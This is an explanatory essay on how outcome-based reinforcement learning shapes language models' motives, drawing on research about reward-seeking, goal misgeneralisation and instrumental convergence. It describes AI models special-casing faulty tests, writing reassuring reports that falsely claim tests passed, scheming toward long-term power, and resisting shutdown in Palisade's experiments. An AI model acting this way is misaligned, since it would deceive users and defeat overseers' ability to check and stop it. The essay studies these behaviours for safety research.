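# Predicting Trained AI Models: Outcome-Seeking, Reward-Seeking and Text Prediction

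## How language models are trained

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents that edit files and run programs for users. Developers train language models in two broad phases. They first train a network to predict a very large body of existing text. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, until it does useful work.

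Much of that further training now scores results, such as whether code passed its tests or whether the answer to a maths problem was right. Researchers disagree about how this scoring shapes a model, and therefore about how to predict its behaviour in situations that its training never covered. Some expect the model to pursue results, and some expect it to pursue the score. Others think that it still predicts what a certain character would write, as it did at the start, or that it runs on a collection of habits. Much of the dispute is about which of a model's traits the training procedure determines and which it leaves open.

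### Predicting the next token

During pre-training the network works through books, news articles, code and forum threads, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next, averaged over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

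Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A token has a loss of 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, and zero if the model gave it 1. After each batch of text, an optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

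Developers watch the loss closely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts the loss on its internal code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the models assign to the right token has risen from about 37% to a little over 45%. Over this seemingly small gain, models went from holding fluent conversations to producing new results in mathematics.

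A network must learn more than phrasing to predict text well. For example, it needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*. They also gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, a continuation that depends on what each character wants and knows. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate in this way, with its own traits and aims.

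A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a dozen or so sample conversations in which the Assistant behaves helpfully, and lets the model continue the text. This input makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's parameters.

### Imitation and preference scores

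Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists the methods of post-training as supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. People write the answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same loss as before, now computed over the tokens of the answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity, and that models which learn to use tools purely by imitation tend to copy fixed patterns and recover badly from errors that the demonstrations didn't cover.

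In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The version that turned base models into popular chatbots bases its scores on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model is trained to write answers that this network scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a single-step decision problem, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one score. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel that post-training targets a narrower persona and optimises for outputs that people like and find useful, whereas pre-training optimises for imitating the web.

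### Scoring the outcome

Outcome training is reinforcement learning that scores the result of an attempt rather than the steps taken. The grader, which can be a test suite, another program, a person or a second model, assigns a score called the reward. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. For a mathematics problem, the grader compares the final answer with a known answer, and for code it runs tests. In longer tasks, the model takes many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the error and trying again, and it observes only part of the system it is changing. In Zhang and colleagues' general formulation, the model receives a reward for completing the task, sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way, and zero otherwise.

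Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the example of a developer who takes a software project with a missing feature, makes a thousand identical copies, and sets a thousand agents to work on them in parallel. The essay argues that easy repetition matters as much as a checkable result, and that this helps explain why models have learned coding faster than they have learned to operate websites, because a thousand agents cannot all practise on Amazon's checkout page. Pachocki told *Nature*, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, that classic reinforcement learning works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, while human feedback can handle messier problems but does not scale as well.

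Graders make mistakes, so they can reward incorrect work. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a calendar program pass its tests, some of which the agent can read. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test in a hidden suite and 0 otherwise. One test, which is in both the readable file and the hidden suite, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A correct program therefore gets a reward of 0, but the agent can get 1 by adding a special case for 1900.

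### What the reward does to the model

Suppose the model makes $N$ attempts at a task. The basic policy-gradient update changes the parameters in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule for choosing actions. The action $a_{i,t}$ is what the model did at step $t$ of attempt $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ is all the input it had at that step. $R_i$ is the reward for the whole attempt, which is compared with a baseline $b$, commonly the average reward. The gradient of the log-probability at the end of the formula is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Each attempt moves the parameters in that direction if its reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below, in proportion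 to the difference.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the calendar task. Two include the special line for 1900 and earn a reward of 1. The other six get the calendar right and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so every action in the two passing attempts gets a weight of +0.75, and every action in the six correct ones gets −0.25. The update makes the special line more likely. It also reinforces whatever else the agent did in the passing attempts, such as a needless file listing, because all actions in an attempt get the same weight. Zhang and colleagues consider working out which step earned the reward to be one of the critical unsolved problems in this kind of training. If all eight attempts had passed, or all eight had failed, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

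Current algorithms keep this core. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much a single update can change an action's probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised, uses the average score of a group of attempts as its baseline, as in the calendar example. It then divides each attempt's difference from that baseline by the spread of the group's scores.

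Imitation fits the same formula. If a human-written answer replaces the model's own attempt and each of its tokens gets a weight of 1, the sum becomes the step that lowers the prediction loss on that answer. So the stages of training differ much more in who wrote the text and how much weight its tokens get than in the operation they perform on the network.

The reward enters the update only as part of a multiplier on the gradient, which the training program applies after the grader has scored the attempt. Nothing the model reads has to contain the reward or mention a grader. All eight calendar attempts could run without any mention of scores, and the update would be the same. This is why the same arithmetic can support opposite predictions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes both: some people predict that powerful models will learn to pursue reward for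 its own sake, and others reply that reward merely "chisels" patterns of thought into a model. A model can still know about reward and graders, because base models learn from text that often discusses reinforcement learning, and a prompt that mentions tests gives a capable model grounds to guess what the grader will check.

### How large a part outcome training plays

The few public figures suggest that reinforcement learning's share of training computation is growing. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek spent 3.75% as much computation on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pre-training, while OpenAI's computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to the successor o3. In February 2026, the code editor company Cursor reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training its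 coding model took more computation than pre-training the base model, though this is one company's statement about a specialised product. Scale AI, which provides training data to DeepMind, Meta and others, now works mostly on reinforcement learning, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). The fitted scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) implies that the best share for reinforcement learning keeps rising as total computation grows, though this is an extrapolation to models that nobody trained.

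Prediction is still an important part of training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever-larger pre-training to reinforcement learning, with notably little progress in scaling pre-training. But OpenAI's loss curve then dropped steeply in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads that curve as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, and that pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3. This is plausible, but the curve cannot show exactly how much each kind of training contributed, because loss measures only prediction. As OpenAI acknowledges, letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers makes it much more capable without lowering the loss. In *A technical report on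 Composer 2*, Rush writes that Cursor's team also found that a lower pre-training loss led to better results from reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Treating a system as an agent

Knowing the update rule is not enough to predict what a finished model will do. A forecaster needs some shorter description of the model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one, which he called the intentional stance. The forecaster treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This method works well on a chess program. Someone who knows the game can predict that the program will take an undefended queen without reading its code. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, which predicts a thing's behavior from how it is meant to function, as when we expect an alarm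 clock set for seven to ring at seven. For Dennett, a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably counts as having beliefs and desires, but a forecaster can use the method without accepting that claim.

"Motivation" also has a behavioural definition: a model has a motivation towards X if we can predict its choices well by assuming that it picks what it expects to lead to X. This definition makes no claim about the model's internal mechanism. A rough test is to change which action leads to X, make sure that the model can tell, and see whether its choice changes too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that motivations matter because different ones can produce nearly identical behaviour in training and radically different behaviour once the model is in use.

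The calendar agent's behavior can be explained in very different ways. Suppose it writes the special line for 1900 and reports that the tests pass. According to the outcome-seeking account, it chose the line because it expected the line to change the program so that the tests pass, as the user had asked. According to the reward-seeking account, it chose the line because it believed the grader would reward that choice. If the model is a predictor of text, it wrote what the Assistant, the character that users meet, would plausibly write at that point in such a session. If it runs on learned habits, it patched what the failing test pointed to because training had reinforced that move, which need not serve any goal.

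## What training success reveals about motives

Outcome training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If training rewarded a coding agent for passing tests, we can fairly safely infer that it will try to pass tests on tasks like those in training. What it does on other tasks depends on why it passed the tests, and its success in training doesn't reveal this, because any reason that produced the same code would have earned the same reward.

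### From working code to deployment

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines this inference in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. He treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations inside the model that influence its actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Mallen asks which patterns lead to actions that cause those same patterns to gain influence.

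When a coding agent writes working code during training, the tests pass. The passing tests give the attempt a high score, which the training program turns into a high reward. The update then reinforces the patterns that led to the code, and those patterns influence what the model does in deployment, when people use it for real work.

An agent can aim at any link in this chain, such as working code, passing tests, the score, the reward or its own continued use. As long as each link reliably leads to the next, agents with these different aims write the same program and get the same reward. An agent can also get high reward while aiming at something outside the chain, such as raising the copy of the reward that the training program saves in a log file. The log has no effect on the update, but if passing the tests is the agent's best way to raise the logged number, it will pass the tests and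 training will reinforce it. This would change only if the agent found a way to edit the log directly.

In the calendar task, the test for 1900 is faulty, so code that works and code that passes the tests are no longer the same. Here training does distinguish between two motivations, and it favours the one the developer did not intend. Mallen concludes that when the reward is flawed, the intended motivation is generally not the one training favours most. The model can still end up with the intended motivation if that motivation has other advantages.

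The calendar reward could also change the agent's beliefs without changing its motivation. An agent that tries to do what its developers want, but keeps earning 0 for correct calendars, might come to believe that they want special cases for odd tests. It would then write the same line for 1900 as an agent that seeks to pass tests as an end in itself. If the developers convinced both agents that special cases are unwelcome, only the agent trying to do what they want would have a reason to stop writing them.

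### Three families that fit training equally well

Mallen calls a motivation maximally fit if acting on it gains as much influence in deployment as acting on any motivation could. He describes three families of such motivations.

Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something shortly before it in the causal chain. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the same reasoning makes several similar aims about as plausible, such as being deployed whatever the reward. Schemers aim at something beyond deployment, such as power decades from now. They score well in training because they could not pursue that goal if training altered them or developers shelved them. Mallen calls the remaining family "kludges", which are mixtures of narrower motivations that together cover whatever the graders reward. A kludge might include motivations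 to pass tests, special-case the ones that look wrong, and flatter the user when a second model scores the reply.

All three families would write the special line for 1900, but Mallen expects them to behave differently in deployment. A schemer will try to gain long-term power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A fitness-seeker will probably keep following whatever local pressures act on it. A mixture's behaviour depends on its parts, so some mixtures would carry on much as they did in training, and others might do nothing that looks goal-directed.

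Mixtures are the hardest of the three to test. Mallen's definition counts even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation, and he acknowledges that enough such motivations can describe any behaviour. Saying that a model has a mixture of motivations is therefore a prediction only if one also specifies which motivations are in the mixture and when each applies.

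### What breaks the tie

Mallen compares his argument to Bayesian inference, which makes the problem easy to state. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two candidate motivations and let $S$ be the model's success in training. Then

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid S)}{P(m_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid m_1)}{P(S \mid m_2)} \times \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}$$

If both motivations lead to success equally reliably, the first ratio on the right is 1, and looking at the reward doesn't change the odds between them. Those odds then depend only on the prior odds, that is, on which motivations a network tends to acquire.

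Pre-training is one source of such dispositions. Mallen notes that current models still behave substantially like the text predictors they started as, even after reinforcement learning. This may favor the motivations that developers intend, since developers can describe them in text that the model learns from. He expects the influence of pre-training to shrink as the amount of reinforcement learning grows.

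Schemers and fitness-seekers have an advantage over mixtures in simplicity, because a single goal covers every context. But a schemer must also reason that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves the long-term goal. In training, reward always serves that goal, so the reasoning never changes what the schemer does. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning might therefore atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker. Mixtures have an advantage in speed, because following a specific rule of thumb takes less computation than working out what will earn reward.

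There is also a counting argument for expecting schemers. Very many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, and only a few targets would make it a fitness-seeker, so a goal picked at random is more likely to produce a schemer. One commenter on Mallen's essay objected that counting is invalid without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, because the number of possible goals matters only if training is roughly equally likely to produce each one, and the argument gives no reason to think it is.

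Varied training tasks also push an agent towards a single broad goal. An agent with only narrow motivations will keep meeting tasks that none of them covers, and on those tasks the training update strengthens whatever more general pattern happened to produce the answer. But developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and then one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

Developers also test models before release, so a model must pass these tests to be deployed. A strict reward-seeker would reveal itself by accepting an openly offered reward for bad behaviour, whereas a schemer would have good reason to decline. Testing can therefore remove some unintended motivations while leaving those that are hardest to detect.

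These considerations conflict, and Mallen does not assign them weights. His argument gives forecasters a list of candidate motives and a reason to distrust anyone who infers one of them from training success alone.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of the problem uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran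 on to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it purely by behaviour, without assuming that the system represents a goal internally. The paper also distinguishes it from specification gaming, which occurred in the calendar task because the grader rewarded the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent learned to pursue something else even though the reward was exactly what the designers wanted.

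In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that only moved right, at random heights, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small lead plausibly comes from its skill at staying alive, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They were promoting a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, but the figures for the ordinary agent do not depend on that method. In Langosco and colleagues' own comparison, however, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

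The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. So two parts of one system, trained on the same reward, had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

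Another of their games shows an agent becoming motivated by an early step toward the reward. The agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

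An agent can ignore reward even when it can see it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated more and more negative reward, even though its input included its past reward. This behaviour shows that the agent had learned to follow its partner rather than to seek reward.

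These small networks were not trained on text and had no information about graders, so their particular mistakes are weak evidence about which motivation a language model will acquire. But the same ambiguity arises with language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before computing an expression. When they asked for the value of 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model replied "What's 6?" All ten examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask something first".

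### Rare exceptions and early lessons

Adding a few revealing cases to training can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when such cases can be too rare to matter. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which the true goal and a stand-in for it recommend different behaviour. Scale the total reward in each situation to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that perfectly pursues the stand-in loses nothing where the two goals agree, and at most 1 where they differ. Its average loss is therefore at most

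$$\alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha) \times 0 = \alpha$$

Real training stops short of the best possible score by up to some amount $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the agent with the wrong goal scores well enough to count as a success. It can still do very badly in deployment, where the two goals may differ most of the time. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. As in Mallen's argument, which acceptable agent results from training depends on the network's dispositions.

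Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score, so that an agent that ignores the true goal keeps meeting the cases that expose it. In their experiments, methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. The remedy also assumes that the reward is reliable in those cases. This assumption fails for the calendar agent, because the grader is wrong about the revealing case, the year 1900, and more practice on it would teach the agent to follow the test.

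The last reward an agent trained on is not enough to predict what it will pursue, because earlier training and the order of training also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which it reached first. Training had not required consistent preferences between such pairs, but when the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and swapping the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

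In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows evidently depends on details of the network and the task, and extrapolating either result to language models would be rash.

### What each account predicts for the calendar agent

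We can now use the calendar task to distinguish between the four accounts, provided the situation changes in the right way. In the table, we assume that the outcome-seeker aims for a working calendar.

| Account | The agent can see the wrong test | The agent learns that the grader prefers something the user does not | No grader exists | The task is not coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeking | Leaves 1900 as an ordinary year and reports the faulty test | Follows the user | Works as carefully as before | Pursues the result that the task calls for |
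| Reward-seeking | Adds the special line | Follows the grader | Uncertain: may act as if a grader were present, or fall back on other motivations | Works out how such a task would probably be graded |
| Text prediction | Does what the Assistant would plausibly do in such a session | Follows the user, if the Assistant is a helpful character | Carries on in character | Shows the same character traits |
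| Learned habits | Patches whatever the failing test points to, if training reinforced that | Carries on as before until further training | Carries on as before if the task looks familiar | Depends on which habits the new task triggers |

The special line alone is weak evidence of motive, since even an outcome-seeker would write it if its goal were to pass tests. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training draws out and refines one particular character, the Assistant. On this text-prediction account, a forecaster can make a firm prediction only if they know whether the Assistant cuts corners.

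A conflict between what the grader rewards and what the user wants is more revealing, because only a reward-seeker changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They also point out that exploiting a grader does not imply seeking reward, or the reverse. A model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without considering reward, and a reward-seeker may behave impeccably if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

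The reward-seeking account becomes ambiguous if there is no grader. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges this, but suggests that a reward-seeker would probably act on the chance that it is still in training.

Real models may well fit more than one row of the table. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt speculates that today's models seek apparent success fairly generally, while a mixture of narrower motivations drives much of their behavior. Such a model would add the special line and describe the work as finished. It would also make an essay or a business plan look better than it was if it could.

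### Where the selection argument may fail

Mallen's argument assumes that training comes close to the best-scoring behaviour. Redwood Research concedes that it is hard to know how close the final motivations will be. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using some tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them. The claim that the three families behave alike in training also assumes that there is one best way to behave. If several strategies earn the top score, different motivations could favour different strategies, and training behaviour would then reveal more about motives.

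The argument also leaves out the particular steps by which a model develops its motivations. Mallen's own example is a model that tries a way of cheating early in training, gets caught and penalised a few times, and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded later. A causal diagram of a single typical episode cannot represent this history. Brown and Young's results suggest that such histories matter, at least in small networks.

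Reflection is another omission, and perhaps the most important one in Mallen's view. A capable model may think about its own aims, and the aims it keeps afterwards may not be the ones that training favoured most. Redwood Research expects fitness-seeking to be especially fragile under reflection. "Reward" is a clear enough target inside a coding task, but it gives little guidance to a model that could control the whole process that rewards it.

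A model's motivations may also change after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a goal could arise in just one running copy of a model and spread to others through shared memory or shared text. As an example of a trait spreading in roughly this way, it cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

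## The case for treating models as outcome-seekers

The case for outcome-seeking starts from long tasks, such as moving a company's records to a new database or running a research project for months. Success on a short coding task is consistent with almost any motive, but far fewer kinds of system could succeed at these longer ones. If only a system that steers towards the finished result can do such work reliably, then reliable success helps a forecaster predict what the system will do next.

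### The argument from long tasks

Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance. Partway through the database move, a software library turns out to lack a function, the test server goes down, and another team changes the format of the records. If each of thirty steps can turn out in three ways, an agent would need a plan with about 200 trillion branches to have instructions for every combination, and the plan would still cover only the surprises that its author thought of.

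A system that reliably finishes long tasks has to find another way to the same end state whenever something unexpected happens. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate, because it gets there however its opponent plays. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might say it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and implies nothing about feelings or internal mechanism. Soares considers the link between wanting and the ability to complete long tasks almost a tautology, since an agent that switched targets at every setback would rarely reach its original one.

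Training that rewards only finished tasks favours this kind of steering, and favours it more as tasks get longer. Suppose one agent recovers from an obstacle 90% of the time and another 99%. On tasks with a single obstacle, they succeed almost equally often and earn nearly the same reward. On tasks with fifty obstacles, the first agent finishes $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of its attempts, and the second finishes $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. Training reinforces whatever produced the successful attempts, which on the longer tasks is mostly the ability to recover.

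Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion with a stricter definition. They define a system as planning towards a goal if it internally represents possible outcomes and which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses both representations to choose plans that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. They expect training to produce such systems because planning makes efficient use of limited data. A forecaster can treat a model as an outcome-seeker without accepting the claim about internal representations. But if the claim is true, it is a reason to expect the model to keep steering towards the outcomes it favours in unfamiliar situations, where a model with only a list of learned responses would have none that applied.

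Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), argues by elimination. An AI that founded and ran innovative companies for years could not be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks that in practice only two things could explain how it finds the right ones. It could be a consequentialist, meaning that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, or it could imitate skilled people. He expects consequentialist systems to be ruthless by default, because the search will use any means that the objective does not rule out.

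This argument applies less directly to today's language models than to the future systems Byrnes makes his prediction about, which would go far beyond what people have written down. He credits the abilities of today's models almost entirely to imitation. Models imitate text by people who pursue goals and work around setbacks, so a good imitator would show some persistence without being trained on outcomes. Byrnes's readers objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, which is a reason to be less sure that imitation still explains so much.

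A little direct evidence suggests that coping with surprises matters for longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple, automatically generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. In the paper's preliminary results, scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a 0.95 correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks. The correlation could also arise because some models are better than others at everything, and it doesn't show what the adaptable models were aiming at.

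Soares also claims, with less argument, that an AI may not pursue the outcome it was trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants before humans invented birth control. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to end up with exactly the goal its programmers intended, and more likely to have a mix of goals that went along with it in training.

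### Working code, passing tests and looking finished

A coding agent could aim for at least three outcomes. The intended outcome is a program that works, the measured outcome is a program that passes its tests, and apparent success is work that looks finished to whoever checks it. On most tasks a single program achieves all three, so we can tell them apart only on a task where something has gone wrong. The calendar task, with its faulty test for the year 1900, is one example, and the table gives two more.

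| Situation | Aims at a working program | Aims at passing tests | Aims at apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year | Leaves 1900 alone and reports the faulty test | Adds the special line and has no reason to hide it | Adds the special line and describes the calendar as finished |
| The program has a bug that no test covers | Fixes the bug | Leaves the bug | Leaves the bug unless the user is likely to notice |
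| The test server is down | Checks the program in other ways and reports that the tests did not run | Tries to get the tests running | Writes a reassuring report, which may claim that the tests passed |

The agent's report often reveals more about its aim than its code does. Agents that aim to pass the tests and agents that aim to appear successful both add the line for 1900, but only those that aim to appear successful gain by not mentioning it in the report.

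An agent that aims to pass tests still differs from a reward-seeker, because it would keep making the tests pass even if it learned that a person would grade the work instead.

Ngo and colleagues propose that, all else equal, a model is more likely to acquire a goal that correlates more consistently with reward. When a test suite assigns the score, passing the tests correlates perfectly with reward, and writing working code correlates slightly less well. When a person or a second model assigns the score after looking at the work, how good the work looks correlates best. Ngo and colleagues cite an early case in which researchers used human feedback to train a claw to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, and the human judges rewarded it because it seemed to be grasping the ball.

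Developers use both kinds of grader. A model that looks successful to the grader earns reward from both, since failing tests look bad too. All else equal, mixed training therefore favors apparent success over either of the other targets. But pre-training may make some targets much easier to acquire than others.

### Staying on as a means to an end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal.

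A simple calculation gives the thesis some support. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or avoid it and choose among three others. If we draw the values of all four end states independently from the same distribution, the shutdown state is best a quarter of the time. Three quarters of such agents would therefore avoid shutdown, although none of them values staying on for its own sake. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind for agents that pursue random goals optimally.

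However, the goals that models acquire in training are not random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Avoiding shutdown can then help with one goal and still be a bad choice given all of them.

If outcome training makes models seek outcomes, it should also make them pursue instrumental goals more often. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested this by comparing models trained directly on outcome rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. It reported more instrumental behaviour in the outcome-trained group. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 written scenarios in which models might, for example, evade shutdown, copy themselves or hide unwanted behaviour. But the two groups also differed in many ways besides their type of training,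 so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by running the same benchmark on successive snapshots of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is a form of outcome training. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental. The share of instrumental answers was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 46.1% at step 200 of outcome training. It fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, tested only after fine-tuning and at the end of outcome training, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

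The early peak is weak evidence of anything, because most of the rise came before outcome training began, and the snapshots on either side of step 200 scored 34.2% and 38.2%, about the same as at the start of that stage. The final drop is better supported, because the finished model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 scenarios and started on only 3. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this drop, but all are below 0.05. A second judging model agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, but on 88% of the finished model's answers.

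Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote, and many of their scenarios come close to asking for the behaviour. One asks an AI organising a conference how it would handle climate sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they answer, so changes in reasoning length could account for some of the drop. Even so, the result counts against the simple expectation that more outcome training always leads to more instrumental reasoning. The study is a weaker test of the long-task argument, because a model has little reason to gather resources or avoid interruption when its task is to produce a maths or coding answer that a program can check.

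### The shutdown experiments

The best-known evidence of a model pursuing an instrumental goal comes from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish had thirteen models work through a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model saw a message that running the command again would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

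The team then told the models in the prompt to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

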